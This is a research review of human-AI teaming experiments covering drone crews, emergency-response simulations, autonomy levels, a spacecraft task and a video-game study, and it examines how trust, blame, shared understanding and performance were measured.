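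*Coordination training* was meant to make people share information sooner. In the practice mission, the pilot waited 20 seconds, instead of the usual 60, before sending or requesting information that the crew needed. Participants also saw slides encouraging them to share essential information. *Calibration training* was meant to lower expectations. Participants read in the slides that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, so they would have to be persistent. In the practice mission, the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher told participants to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

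The table compares each kind of special training with ordinary training.

| Outcome | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Recovery from pilot failures, including a cyber-attack | Better | No clear difference |
| Target processing efficiency | Better | No clear difference |
| Pushes per pull | More | No clear difference |
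| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |
| Trust on a longer survey | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Johnson and colleagues had instead predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and calibration training with pilot failures. After seeing the results, they suggested that people who are used to sending information promptly will also keep sending it to a confused pilot. Some equipment failures needed more improvisation. In one, the photographer's messages stopped reaching the pilot, so the navigator had to relay them, which the training had not prepared crews to do.

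This result is better evidence of entrainment than the second drone experiment. The pilot followed the same script for all crews after the practice mission, so any lasting difference had to come from the humans. It is unclear how much they learned from the pilot's example and how much from the slides.

Crews given the other training, called "calibration", ended up trusting the pilot more, although it failed on the same schedule in every crew. Nobody checked whether this higher trust better matched what the pilot could do, so the training may not deserve its name. The warning may simply have given people an excuse for the pilot's mistakes.

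### Failures, trust and performance

Three claims are easy to confuse: that failures lower trust, that low trust harms coordination, and that poor performance lowers trust. McNeese and colleagues write that low trust causes performance problems, but in the same discussion they leave open which comes first. In the journal version, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021), McNeese, Demir and colleagues more cautiously describe low trust and performance problems as associated.

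The claim that failures lower trust has the best support, but these experiments don't prove it. No group of crews flew without failures, so trust might have fallen anyway as people tired of writing to the pilot from templates. People in the high-performing crews did enjoy working with the pilot less by the end. The 22 crews also first rated their trust after three missions with failures, so they have no baseline. The training study did measure trust after a mission without failures. It also gives indirect evidence that failures lower trust, because a warning about malfunctions kept trust up, which it should not have done if boredom alone caused the decline.

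A direct test would vary how often the agent is wrong. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, using a task where software looked for troop movements in satellite data. The software was right 67 percent of the time in some sessions and 84 percent in others, and participants did not know which version they had. A drone experiment could vary pilot failures in the same way.

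The study found little evidence that low trust harms coordination in this task. Calibration training raised trust on the single question, but crews did not share information better, work faster or recover more often. Crews with coordination training trusted the pilot less than crews with calibration training did, but still recovered from more pilot failures than crews with ordinary training. Low trust probably did little harm because nobody else could fly the drone, so a navigator who distrusted the pilot still had to send it the next waypoint. Trust might matter more if the humans could take over the controls. With ten crews per group, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

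Demir and colleagues found that crews with moderate trust in the pilot recovered best from its failures. But participants rated their trust at the end of each session, after the failures had happened. Dealing with the failures might have changed how much a crew trusted the pilot, so the finding can't show that moderate trust helped crews recover.

The designs can't show whether poor performance lowers trust either. The 22 crews saw their scores after every mission, next to the average for earlier crews, so people in a weak crew had reason to think less of their teammates. But a careless navigator could cause both the low score and the photographer's low trust. To test this properly, researchers could show randomly chosen crews a false low score. An easier option is to check whether performance in the first session predicts later changes in trust, and whether trust after the first session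 predicts later performance.

### Reading trust from the simulator

Two surveys per person can't show whether trust changed gradually over nine missions or all at once during the cyber-attack. Rindfuss and colleagues collected 2,304 observations from 12 people, or 192 per person on average, along with signals such as heart activity, breathing and eye movements. Their model predicted trust fairly well in trials that weren't used to train it, though they did not test it on new people.

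In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues reanalyzed the ten-mission experiment and the training study, looking at the activity of the whole system. Every second, they recorded 39 signals from the messages, the aircraft and the controls, and calculated *entropy*, which measures how varied the system's states are over a short period. Entropy is low when the crew and aircraft stay in one routine and high when they move through many states. The researchers call changes in entropy *reorganization*.

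Crews reorganized more during failures than during routine flight. Their speed in reorganizing was consistently related to their efficiency at targets, and less consistently to their mission scores. Grimm and colleagues also calculated a recovery score by subtracting a crew's efficiency at the target with the failure from its efficiency at the next target. If a crew scores 600 and then 850, its recovery score is 250. A crew that scores 850 both times gets zero, as does a crew that scores 300 both times. A low recovery score can therefore mean that the failure barely affected the crew or that the crew performed poorly at both targets.

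A Georgia Tech study tried to link reorganization to reported trust. It used 21 crews in the same simulator, some with the actual synthetic pilot and some with an experimenter in that role. The researchers calculated entropy for ten kinds of activity, such as turns, alarms and use of the controls, and used these figures and the type of pilot to predict trust scores. The model seemed to explain 91 percent of the variation in those scores.

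That figure is weak evidence because the model had 11 predictors and only 20 crews, after the researchers removed one crew that had an outsized influence. With 20 crews, 11 random predictors would explain about 58 percent of the variation on average. Several predictors also overlapped heavily. When the researchers combined the entropy measures and pilot type into three broader factors, the model explained 25 percent and was no longer significant (p = .191). One factor, which mixed turns, alarms, resource use and pilot type, was barely significant by itself. The study doesn't show that reorganization reveals trust, but it is a reason to try again with more crews.

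### Repairing trust

None of these drone experiments compared methods of trust repair, such as an apology, an explanation or a period of good performance after a failure. Calibration training comes closest, but it took place before the failures and worked by making them less surprising.

*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a simpler task, in which people looked for patterns with help from a computer, an avatar or a human agent. People trusted the more humanlike helpers less at first, but they lost less trust in them when the help got worse, and that trust was easier to repair.

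It isn't clear that designers should want this, because someone who keeps trusting an advisor that has become unreliable will follow more bad advice. The cyber-attack is an extreme case, since the hijacked pilot kept assuring the crew that it was on course. An agent that is good at winning back trust would be especially dangerous in that situation. Repairing trust is useful only if the agent has fixed the problem or people learn when not to rely on it.

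### Who gets the blame

People can lose trust in a teammate without blaming it. A photographer might stop trusting a faulty pilot but blame its programmers, or blame the navigator for not noticing the problem. The drone experiments did not measure blame, and studies elsewhere have found conflicting results. Gall and Stanton cite one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged a crash caused by automation more harshly.

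The kind of decision may affect blame. In another study they describe, participants read about a drone pilot who could either risk killing a child by launching a strike on terrorists or risk a terrorist attack by canceling it. Participants blamed a human pilot much more for canceling than for launching, but blamed an artificial agent about equally for both. About 72 percent were comfortable making moral judgments about an AI agent, compared with 51 percent for an autonomous drone.

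Rank also seems to affect blame. Gall and Stanton had 31 people guide aircraft to safety in a video game with advice from an artificial teammate. The teammate appeared as a human or a machine and ranked below, level with or above the participant. People accepted more advice from humanlike and lower-ranked teammates, and took more of the blame when they failed with them. The humanlike teammates also greeted participants aloud while the machinelike ones stayed silent, so voice may have mattered as much as appearance. In earlier studies, people likewise took more responsibility for failures when a robot was their subordinate or peer, and blamed it more when it was their supervisor.

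Such studies measure whom people blame, which may differ from who is at fault. All the artificial teammates in the aircraft game had the same error rates, so better advice does not explain why people took more blame when paired with a junior, humanlike one. If this also happens at work, people could take the blame for an agent's mistakes because of how its designers made it look.

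## Teams with one agent, two agents or a new agent

In the drone experiments, each AI pilot worked with two humans from the first mission, so the results can't show what happens when agents outnumber people or when an agent joins people who already have their own way of working. Researchers at Clemson University have since varied the number of agents in three-member teams, and a Northwestern University study added an AI newcomer to teams after their first round of work.

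### Emergency crews with one or two agents

The Clemson researchers used NeoCITIES, a simulation in which three players respond to emergencies in a fictional city. One player controls the police, another the fire service and another the hazardous-materials unit. A tanker collision, for example, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck, so all three players have to send something. Some events need the vehicles in a particular order, and every event expires if the team is too slow.

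In *Let's Think Together!* (2022), Schelble and colleagues compared teams of three humans, two humans with one agent, and one human with two agents. People trusted the agents less when they had no human teammate. They also felt that they shared less understanding with agents than with humans. The measured similarity of members' mental models was less consistent in teams with agents than in all-human teams, though not necessarily lower. Shared understanding developed over time in all the teams, but specific messages about the task and explicitly stated goals mattered more in teams with agents.

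Every team had three members, so each added agent replaced a human. A person working with two agents has more machines to deal with and no other human to compare impressions with, and either could lower trust. Including teams of one human and one agent, or two humans and two agents, would help separate these explanations.

A companion experiment gives clearer evidence about performance. For *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), McNeese, Schelble and colleagues recruited 60 people online and formed ten teams of each type, plus ten all-agent teams for comparison. Each team played five rounds of about five minutes. Scores depended heavily on speed. For example, a team that took 20 seconds on an event with a difficulty of 3 and a 60-second limit lost 1 of 3 possible points.

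| Team | Human participants | Team score | Perceived team cognition (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 30 | Lowest | 74.82 |
| Two humans, one agent | 20 | Middle | 43.78 |
| One human, two agents | 10 | Middle | 43.00 |
| Three agents | 0 | Highest | Not applicable |

Teams with one agent scored about as well as teams with two (p = .948). This may be because an event that needs three vehicles isn't over until the last one arrives, so one slow human can hold up two fast agents. *I See You*, another Clemson experiment with the same types of team, also found that all-human teams did worst, but its teams with two agents did best.

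The 2021 experiment in effect compared experts with beginners. The researchers had trained the agents over 200,000 rounds by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The humans got a page of instructions with short videos, and scores did not improve significantly over the five rounds. Replacing a beginner with a human expert would probably have helped too, as it did in the drone crews.

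Teams with agents also scored higher on situation awareness, but this measure largely repeats the performance score. It gives a team up to three points for sending the right vehicles and up to two for having them arrive close together. An agent can earn many of those points while its human teammates understand little of what is happening. The NeoCITIES experiment therefore supports the advice in *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams* (Schelble, 2025) that researchers should not let an AI teammate's own actions dominate measures of team performance.

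### Shared understanding, felt and measured

The mixed teams scored higher, but their members felt they understood one another less, rating team cognition about 42 percent lower than members of all-human teams did. The paper's abstract gives the gap as 58 percent, apparently because the mixed teams' ratings were about 58 percent *of* the all-human teams' ratings.

The agents couldn't use the chat, which probably explains much of the gap. The survey asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "My teammates consistently demonstrate effective listening skills," and people had good reason to disagree if a teammate never said anything. A human who never used the chat might have received the same rating, but no team included such a person.

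The three parts of the survey together also explained 94 percent of the variation in team scores, but higher ratings went with lower scores. This doesn't show that feeling understood makes a team worse. The analysis pools different kinds of team, like the one that found the inverted U in the drone crews, and the all-human teams had both the highest ratings and the lowest scores.

None of this shows whether the members' mental models overlapped. One way to find out is Pathfinder, a method that turns people's ratings of how closely concepts are related into a network. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) used it to study 71 human teams.

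In an invented example, two NeoCITIES players rate each pair of four concepts from 1 (closely related) to 7 (unrelated).

| Pair of concepts | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker collision – fire truck | 1 | 1 |
| Tanker collision – chemical truck | 2 | 5 |
| Tanker collision – squad car | 2 | 3 |
| Fire truck – chemical truck | 4 | 2 |
| Fire truck – squad car | 5 | 6 |
| Chemical truck – squad car | 6 | 6 |

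In its simplest form, Pathfinder drops the direct link between two concepts if a detour connects them and every step of the detour is shorter than the direct link. Player A puts the fire truck and the chemical truck 4 apart, but both are within 2 of the tanker collision, so Pathfinder drops the link between the trucks. Player A's network has three links, one from the collision to each vehicle. Player B's network also links the collision to the fire truck and the squad car, but it links the chemical truck only to the fire truck.

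A simple similarity score is the number of links that both players have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. A and B share two links out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. If a third player has the same network as A, the three pairs score 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the team's average is 0.67. Researchers can score accuracy the same way, by comparing each player's network with an expert's. A tanker collision needs all three vehicles, so an expert's network would probably look like A's.

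The method is harder to apply to teams that include agents. A team of one human and two agents has no pair of humans to compare, so researchers must decide what counts as an agent's mental model. The agent in the 2021 experiment received the city as a grid of numbers and picked destinations for its vehicles, so it produced no ratings. Researchers could supply ratings for it, but the score would then partly measure how well a person agrees with the researchers.

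Even for human teams, researchers have never settled on one method for measuring shared mental models. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, argued that the use of different methods had held the field back, and pooled 23 studies to test whether the choice of method affects the results.

In the Clemson experiments, people's reports of shared understanding did not reliably match the measured similarity of their mental models. In the 2022 experiment, perceived team cognition was lower in teams with agents, but the similarity scores were inconsistent. In *I See You*, participants' written answers suggested that more detailed spatial information helped teams build accurate shared mental models. With that information, measured similarity tended to be higher in teams with agents and lower in all-human teams, but the comparisons within each type of team were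 inconclusive.

These surveys may partly measure how much people like the AI. *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams* asked people about hypothetical teams and found that an AI's ways of sharing information improved perceived team cognition largely by improving attitudes toward the AI. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) offers rating scales with matching versions for human and AI partners. These should make comparisons fairer, but they still measure perceptions.

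### Trust at the first meeting

People often initially trust an AI teammate less than a human one. *Would you trust an AI team member* (Georganta, 2024) studied how trust emerges in 247 two-member teams and 106 three-member teams. In the two-member teams, people trusted AI partners less because they saw the AI as less trustworthy. Feeling less similar to the AI did not explain the gap.

People can rate an AI lower than a human even when it is about as good. In a word-guessing experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues (*Two Many Cooks*, 2021), teams with agents performed much like all-human teams, but people still found the agents less intelligent and less likeable. This experiment comes closer to comparing humans and agents of equal skill than anything in NeoCITIES.

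Just believing that a teammate is an AI can lead people to complain about it. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes 46 all-human teams, some of whose members thought that one or more of their teammates were agents. *AI-teaming*, an overview of the field by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), reports that participants said the supposed AI was hard to communicate with and got in the way of a shared mental model. These complaints came from interviews, so they don't show whether shared understanding suffered. It might have, since people who think they are writing to a machine may explain less.

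The effect of the label can also be positive. In the first drone experiment, people who thought their pilot was a computer rated it a better team member. Schmutz and colleagues also cite a chess study in which people trusted suggestions from an AI more than suggestions from humans, probably because they knew that computers are better at chess. Expectations about the particular task seem to matter more than a general dislike of machines.

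Schmutz and colleagues also write that trust in AI tends to decline because people overestimate it at first. People can overestimate an AI even if they initially trust it less than a human. Suppose someone trusts a new human colleague at 8 out of 10 and a new AI at 6, when the AI deserves a 4. Trust in the AI starts lower but can still fall, which may be part of why trust in the drone pilot fell in the experiment by McNeese and colleagues.

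### A newcomer named Vero

Larson (2021), in *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, studied what happens when an AI joins people who have already worked together. In the experiment, 149 people in 63 teams worked on survival problems and creative tasks over three rounds. The teams worked by themselves in the first round and with a new teammate named Vero in the other two. Vero was presented as an AI but was actually a hidden person following a script.

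Larson randomly assigned Vero to support taskwork, teamwork or both. Taskwork means working on the problem itself, for instance by suggesting a use for a rope. Teamwork means helping members work together, for instance by keeping time or asking a quiet member for an opinion.

Larson was mainly interested in transactive memory, the shared sense of who knows what. Researchers usually measure it by asking whether members have different expertise, whether they trust one another's knowledge and whether they coordinate smoothly. Larson also asked how people saw Vero's expertise and how they thought Vero saw theirs.

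Suppose Ana knows first aid and Ben can read a map. When Vero, an AI agent, joins them, they have to work out whether it knows more about wounds than Ana does, and whether it will bring a map question to Ben or try to answer it alone. If Ben assumes that Vero will handle the map, the team may lose the benefit of his knowledge without noticing.

Larson found that people's expectations of an AI teammate influenced how they fitted Vero into the team's transactive memory, the members' shared understanding of who knows what. How well they did this was related to how the team communicated. Larson concludes that agents have a unique place in transactive memory, but the experiment can't show this because every newcomer was supposedly an AI, and people also have to work out what a new human colleague knows. Vero always arrived after the first round, so changes between rounds could also come from practice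 or from members getting to know one another.

Teams reacted less well to Vero when it supported only teamwork. Larson thinks people didn't mind the help with teamwork but did mind getting no help with the task. This is consistent with teams reacting better to the version that did both. A human newcomer who kept time and encouraged everyone but didn't help with the task would probably be unpopular too. Testing a fourth version of Vero that supported neither would have shown whether help with teamwork alone was better than no help.

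### Should an agent give all the answers?

In *Should AI Teammates Give All the Answers?* (2025), Schelble and colleagues compared several ways for an AI to share information with its teammates. The most successful version supported the team's memory. In interviews, participants said it made clear what information mattered, when it mattered and who needed it. Teams with this version had better situation awareness and were more likely to overcome system failures. Participants also felt they shared more understanding with both their human and AI teammates.

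This fits the drone research, where an expert pilot seemed to teach the other members to send information without being asked. Whether teams overcame failures is better evidence here than the ratings, because liking the AI isn't enough to overcome a failure.

Schelble reports that having an AI take part in strategy discussions improved performance and situation awareness more when it happened later in a team's life. One plausible reason is that a new team doesn't yet know what its problems are, while after a few rounds people can connect the advice to something that went wrong. Early advice could also discourage people from working out the task for themselves. An experiment that varied only the timing of the advice could help tell these explanations apart.

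### Does an AI member usually make teamwork worse?

Schmutz and colleagues conclude that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust, and that teams with an AI frequently underperform. Their evidence is weaker than these conclusions suggest. They write that mixed teams did worst in the 2021 NeoCITIES experiment, when in fact all-human teams did worst. They also treat the survey ratings as evidence that all-human teams had better shared mental models, although the survey measured only perceptions. The only other study of team composition they count is the one in which people played all the supposed agents.

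The overview's account of coordination has similar problems. It reports that drone crews with an agent coordinated and performed worse than both expert and novice human crews. Crews with the ACT-R pilot processed targets less efficiently than novice crews, but their mission scores were no worse. The overview also cites training research by Johnson's group, which can't show the effect of adding an AI because every crew had a pilot presented as artificial.

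An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues provides stronger support. According to the overview, replacing a human with an AI in a video game caused more coordination failures and lowered performance, partly because the remaining humans put in less effort. The effect was largest in teams with low or medium skill.

The claim about trust has better support, though not for every task. Schmutz and colleagues acknowledge that trust also falls in human teams when a teammate performs badly, so losing trust after failures isn't specific to AI. People's reports of how they work together follow the same pattern as their trust ratings. In *Coordinating Minds*, a 2026 randomized trial, undergraduates in all-human teams reported more mutual learning and more consideration of everyone's ideas than those in teams with an AI collaborator.

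An AI member therefore often makes people feel worse about their team. Its effect on the team's performance depends heavily on how good the agent is and whom it replaces. According to the overview, no study had yet quantitatively linked shared mental models in human-AI teams to performance, so it is premature to blame poor results on a lack of shared understanding.

A fairer test would put two humans in every team and vary only the third member. Some teams would get an agent, and others a human expert who was equally fast and silent. Researchers would tell half of each group that the third member was an AI and the other half that it was a person. They could then compare the two humans' mental models across teams, without having to invent one for the agent.

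## Agents that act without asking: drone control, spacecraft and games

The agents in the NeoCITIES teams were faster than the people, sent their vehicles without asking and couldn't use the chat to explain what they were doing. Any of these traits could have affected how their teammates felt and performed. An agent's *authority* (what it may do without approval) is different from its *skill* (how well it does it) and its *predictability* (how well teammates can anticipate it). For example, a car with the authority to brake by itself could brake at the right moments and still startle the driver every time.

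One group of researchers varied only, or almost only, the agent's authority in a drone-surveillance task. Two other groups gave a human teammate's role to a highly skilled player. In the video game study this player was software, and in the spacecraft simulation it was a human posing as an AI.

### Four drones at four levels of autonomy

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), each participant worked with four simulated drones that searched desert routes for soldiers. The participant watched live video from all four drones and was responsible for labeling each target as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of the five-minute mission, the participant chose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. The drones always flew themselves and photographed the targets they detected, but what happened next depended on the level of autonomy.

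| Level of autonomy | What the drone did with a target | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (level 1) | Photographed it | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Advice (level 4) | Also suggested a label, as in "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY" | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Consent (level 5) | Preselected a label, as in "Maverick marked this target as an ENEMY" | Confirmed the label or changed it |
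| Veto (level 7) | Labeled it and filed it as solved | Could review and change the label, but didn't have to |

The name "veto" is slightly misleading, because the participant could not stop the drone from labeling a target, only correct the label afterward. Under O'Neill's cutoff of level 5, an agent that needs consent to act counts as a teammate, but one that only gives advice does not.

Every participant flew one mission at each level, in an order that varied from person to person. The table shows averages for 41 people, except for the convoy route figures, which are counts.

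| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong convoy route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

People identified more targets and had less stress and a lower workload in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. There were no significant differences on these measures between consent and veto, or between manual and advice.

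The step from advice to consent is the most informative. The drones gave the same information with the same accuracy in both, so better advice can't explain why participants' accuracy rose by four points, or about one target per mission. The only changes were that the software filled in the label in advance and wrote "marked" instead of "thinks." A preselected label saves time and makes people more likely to accept a suggestion that is usually right. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that "thinks" also made people wonder why the drone thought so. The wording and the default changed together, so either could be responsible.

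In the veto missions, participants improved only slightly on the drones' results. The drones found 24 of 26 targets and mislabeled two of those. If the accuracy score counts all 26, a participant who did nothing would have had 22 right, or 85 percent, which is about what people achieved in the manual missions. The actual average was 88.5 percent, or 23 targets, so participants fixed about one of the drones' four errors on average.

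People also supervised less well as the drones' authority increased. They left more wrong labels uncorrected at each higher level, and under veto they found fewer of the missed targets than even under manual. Rebensky and colleagues describe consent as the best level for identifying targets, correcting labels and choosing routes. Their results don't fully support this, since people corrected more labels under advice than under consent and chose no wrong routes under advice. The route results are weak evidence for any level, though, because even the largest difference, four wrong choices against none, gives a p-value of .125 on an exact test.

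### More authority, but no more of a team

Participants' ratings of their trust in the drones did not differ significantly between the levels. The researchers also counted how often people took photographs themselves, which they treated as a sign of distrust. People did this most at the advice level. But the drones missed two targets in every mission, so taking a photograph could be good supervision. People in the manual missions also had less time to take photographs. The researchers had excluded six participants whose trust ratings or photograph counts were far from the average, so the study is less informative about people with strong feelings toward the drones.

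The sense of being a team hardly changed either. Rebensky's group asked participants how much the team actively worked to coordinate its activities, and the average stayed between 3.21 and 3.38 on a four-point scale. At each level, between 10 and 20 percent of participants skipped this question but answered the others. The researchers suggest that the drones may still have felt like tools.

That seems likely, because there was very little to coordinate. The drones followed their routes whatever the participant did and needed no information to do their job. A navigator has to tell the drone pilot where to go next, but these participants could have ignored the drones for a whole veto mission without delaying them. Letting an agent decide more does not by itself create the mutual dependence that O'Neill's definition requires.

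### A spacecraft with three pilots

In other tasks, people depend on one another from second to second and nobody can stop to approve a teammate's move. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, studied a virtual reality task in which three pilots steer one spacecraft through rings. One pilot controls left and right (yaw), another up and down (pitch), and the third speed (thrust). Each has a different view, and random turbulence keeps pushing the craft off course.

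Each run had 15 rings, starting with five large ones and ending with five small ones. The run ended early if the team hit or missed a ring. Teams came in for three sessions at least a day apart. In some runs they had to stay silent, in others they could use only command words such as "faster," and in the rest they could talk freely.

Ten teams consisted of three novices. In 12 others, two novices flew with a thrust pilot called Alice, whom an instructional video described as a state-of-the-art AI that could talk and collaborate with them. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer, so the study involved no AI. It is unclear how many participants believed the story.

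The teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings (p = .0001). Judging by the statistics, the gap was about two standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. The difference was significant on the medium and small rings but not on the large ones, and Qin and colleagues conclude that an AI teammate does more harm when the task is harder.

That conclusion is uncertain. The small rings came last, so a team that failed at a medium ring never tried them. The results for the three ring sizes also don't fit the overall result well. The F statistic, which compares the gap between groups with the spread within them, is 23.3 for the total score but only 0.6, 5.7 and 4.4 for the large, medium and small rings. Those figures are compatible only if teams that did well on one size tended to do badly on another, which would be odd.

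### What happened to the other two pilots

The humans who flew with Alice pressed their controls much more often around each ring than the yaw and pitch pilots in all-human teams did. They also spoke less often and more briefly. Qin and colleagues interpret the extra steering as an attempt to compensate for perceived shortcomings in the AI, and suggest that reduced communication also lowered performance. But communication is unlikely to explain much of the performance gap, because the gap was just as clear in the silent runs (p = .0016) as in the runs with free speech (p = .0013).

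Qin and colleagues also tracked the two pilots' eyes and brain activity. Pupils tend to widen when a person is more alert or under more stress. In all-human teams, the pilots' pupils widened on the way to a ring, narrowed just before it and widened again afterward. With Alice, their pupils were wider throughout and changed less.

People who flew with Alice also blinked more (p = .037), which the researchers say could mean that they were less engaged or under more mental strain. These problems might need different solutions, such as more tasks for a disengaged pilot or a slower spacecraft for an overloaded one.

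The brain recordings are harder still to interpret. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, to measure synchrony, or how closely the two humans' brain signals matched, in four frequency bands. Synchrony differed significantly overall only in the theta band, where it was higher in teams with Alice. In their discussion, the researchers say that Alice reduced synchrony in the alpha and beta bands and link this to poor performance, but the overall differences in those bands were not significant.

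These measurements show that people were in a different physical state when they flew with Alice, but not that this state caused the low scores. The strain could just as well be a result of flying badly, since a pilot whose craft keeps drifting toward the edge of a ring will steer more and probably feel more stressed.

At first, participants rated Alice as less helpful and less of a leader than members of all-human teams rated their own thrust pilot. By the third and final session, these differences had almost disappeared and trust in Alice had risen significantly. But the performance gap between teams with Alice and all-human teams, which was not significant in the first session (p = .11), was significant by the third (p = .001). Participants couldn't have known this because they never saw how an all-human team did. Growing trust in a teammate is therefore poor evidence that the team is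 better off with it.

### Was it the label?

Qin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the presence of an AI, and partly to its limited ability to adapt to people. But Alice was a person, so the limits of AI can't explain the scores. Participants' *belief* that Alice was an AI might explain them, but so could several other differences between the teams.

The all-human teams flew in the first phase of the study and the teams with Alice in the second, so assignment wasn't random. The experimenter used an ordinary monitor while everyone else wore a headset. Because of missed sessions or equipment trouble, the researchers analyzed only 10 of the 23 all-human teams but 12 of the 13 teams with Alice. The all-human teams that remained may have been unusually committed.

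Speed could also explain the extra steering, the wide pupils and the missed rings, even if nobody cared whether Alice was an AI. An expert at the throttle may fly faster than two novices can steer, whereas three novices can slow down together until they learn the task. The experimenter pressed the controls about as often as the novice thrust pilots did, but the spacecraft could still have flown at a different speed.

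The first drone experiment tests the label's effect better because it changed only the description of the pilot, and it found no difference in mission scores. Steering a spacecraft together is a different task, so the label might matter more there. Qin's group could test this by having the same experimenter fly with every team and telling half the teams that the thrust pilot is a person.

### Replacing a partner in Super Mario Party

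Schmutz and colleagues cited the video-game experiment, *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), as evidence that an AI can make a team worse. Players had one minute per round to fetch the ingredients for a recipe. The AI was the game's built-in computer player, not a disguised human, and performance dropped even though the AI was better at the game.

The details come mostly from an interview with Bruce Kogut in Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024). The researchers had 110 two-person teams play 12 rounds. Teams played in pairs on a shared screen, so all four characters could get in one another's way. Everyone had first played some rounds alone, and humans collected an average of 6.4 ingredients per round, compared with the AI's 7.5. Only 3 percent of the humans did better than the AI. After the sixth team round, the researchers replaced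 one member of some teams with the AI.

In the next round, these teams collected 8 percent fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap was half as large over the following four rounds and gone in the final round. If a normal team collects 12.8 ingredients per round, twice the human average, a team would lose about one ingredient in the first round after the swap and half an ingredient in each of the next four. That adds up to about three, which matches the total loss Harvard Business Review reports.

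The harm faded, but the team never got the benefit it might have expected from the AI. If solo scores simply added up, replacing an average human with the AI would have raised the team's score by about 9 percent, from 12.8 to 13.9. This estimate is rough, because players who share a table can't always collect as much as they would alone. By the last round, teams with the AI had only drawn level with the others. The human and the AI may still have been working together less well than two humans would, with the AI's skill making up for it. Six one-minute rounds are too few to show whether the teams with the AI would eventually have pulled ahead.

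### Bumping into each other

According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into their teammates more after an AI joined. They also trusted the AI less after playing with it than before. Harvard Business Review reports that 84 percent preferred their human teammates, although the whole team earned a bonus for doing well.

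Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found that people put in less effort. Performance might have dropped because people couldn't tell where the AI would go next, or because they missed their partner and stopped trying.

The neighboring teams' results are some evidence that anticipation mattered. All-human teams that shared a screen with a team containing an AI also did worse in the first round after the swap, and they accounted for as much of the combined loss as the teams with the AI did. They still had their human partners, so losing a partner can't explain their decline. More likely, the AI's character moved through the shared space in ways they weren't used to, although the change might just have distracted them.

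The best players avoided the harm, and their teams collected slightly more ingredients after getting an AI partner. Kogut advises companies to start by pairing AI with their most skilled workers. A one-minute cooking game is weak evidence for that advice, but a company could test it at little cost.

### An artificial partner or just a new one

The 8 percent figure compares teams that got an AI with teams that stayed together. Any replacement breaks up a partnership, so some of this loss might have occurred with a new human too. The researchers anticipated this in *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019), where they planned to give a third of the teams an AI, give another third a new human player, and leave the rest unchanged. An earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* confirms that they randomly assigned both automated and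 new human players.

When Harvard Business Review asked Kogut whether disruption alone could explain the results, he answered that only the AI had spread the disruption to the neighboring team. This suggests an AI newcomer differs from a human one, but it doesn't show how much of the 8 percent loss in the AI's own team a new human would also have caused.

The plan also varied whether people kept the same partner for the first six rounds or switched every round. Two people who always play together can develop unspoken habits, such as one always taking the left side of the table, while people who keep switching have to talk more. Perkowski and colleagues predicted that an AI would be harder to fit into a team that relied on such habits, because nobody can explain them to a machine.

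Columbia Business School instead says that the routines of highly skilled teams seemed to help them adjust to the AI. This doesn't fit the prediction well, unless skilled teams have a different kind of routine. Another possible explanation is that good players have enough spare attention to dodge a character that moves unexpectedly.

### Which property of the agent mattered?

None of these experiments varied authority, skill and predictability separately.

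| Experiment | Authority | Skill | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four drones | Varied across four levels | Fixed at about 92 percent accuracy | Known error rate, but the errors moved from drone to drone |
| Spacecraft | Same thrust controls in every team | Expert "AI" compared with novices | Mixed up with skill and the AI label |
| Super Mario Party | Same controls as the human partner | AI better than nearly all humans | Mixed up with being new and being artificial |

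The drone study comes closest to isolating the effect of authority, but giving the AI more authority also left the human with less work. In the spacecraft and the game, the AI had the same powers as a human in that role, so extra authority can't explain the lower scores, and neither can a lack of individual skill. The synthetic pilot in the drone crews had a related problem, flying well with software partners but much worse with people.

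Predictability is the best remaining explanation for the result in the game, because people who can't anticipate a teammate will bump into it. It is less clearly the explanation for the spacecraft result, which the experimenter's speed or the AI label could have caused. The label could have affected the game too, since people there also knew their new partner was artificial.

The game researchers originally planned to compare an AI that coordinated well with one that coordinated badly, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists record the designs of their experiments in advance. They dropped this comparison from the main design in October 2019, though their plan allowed for adding it back.

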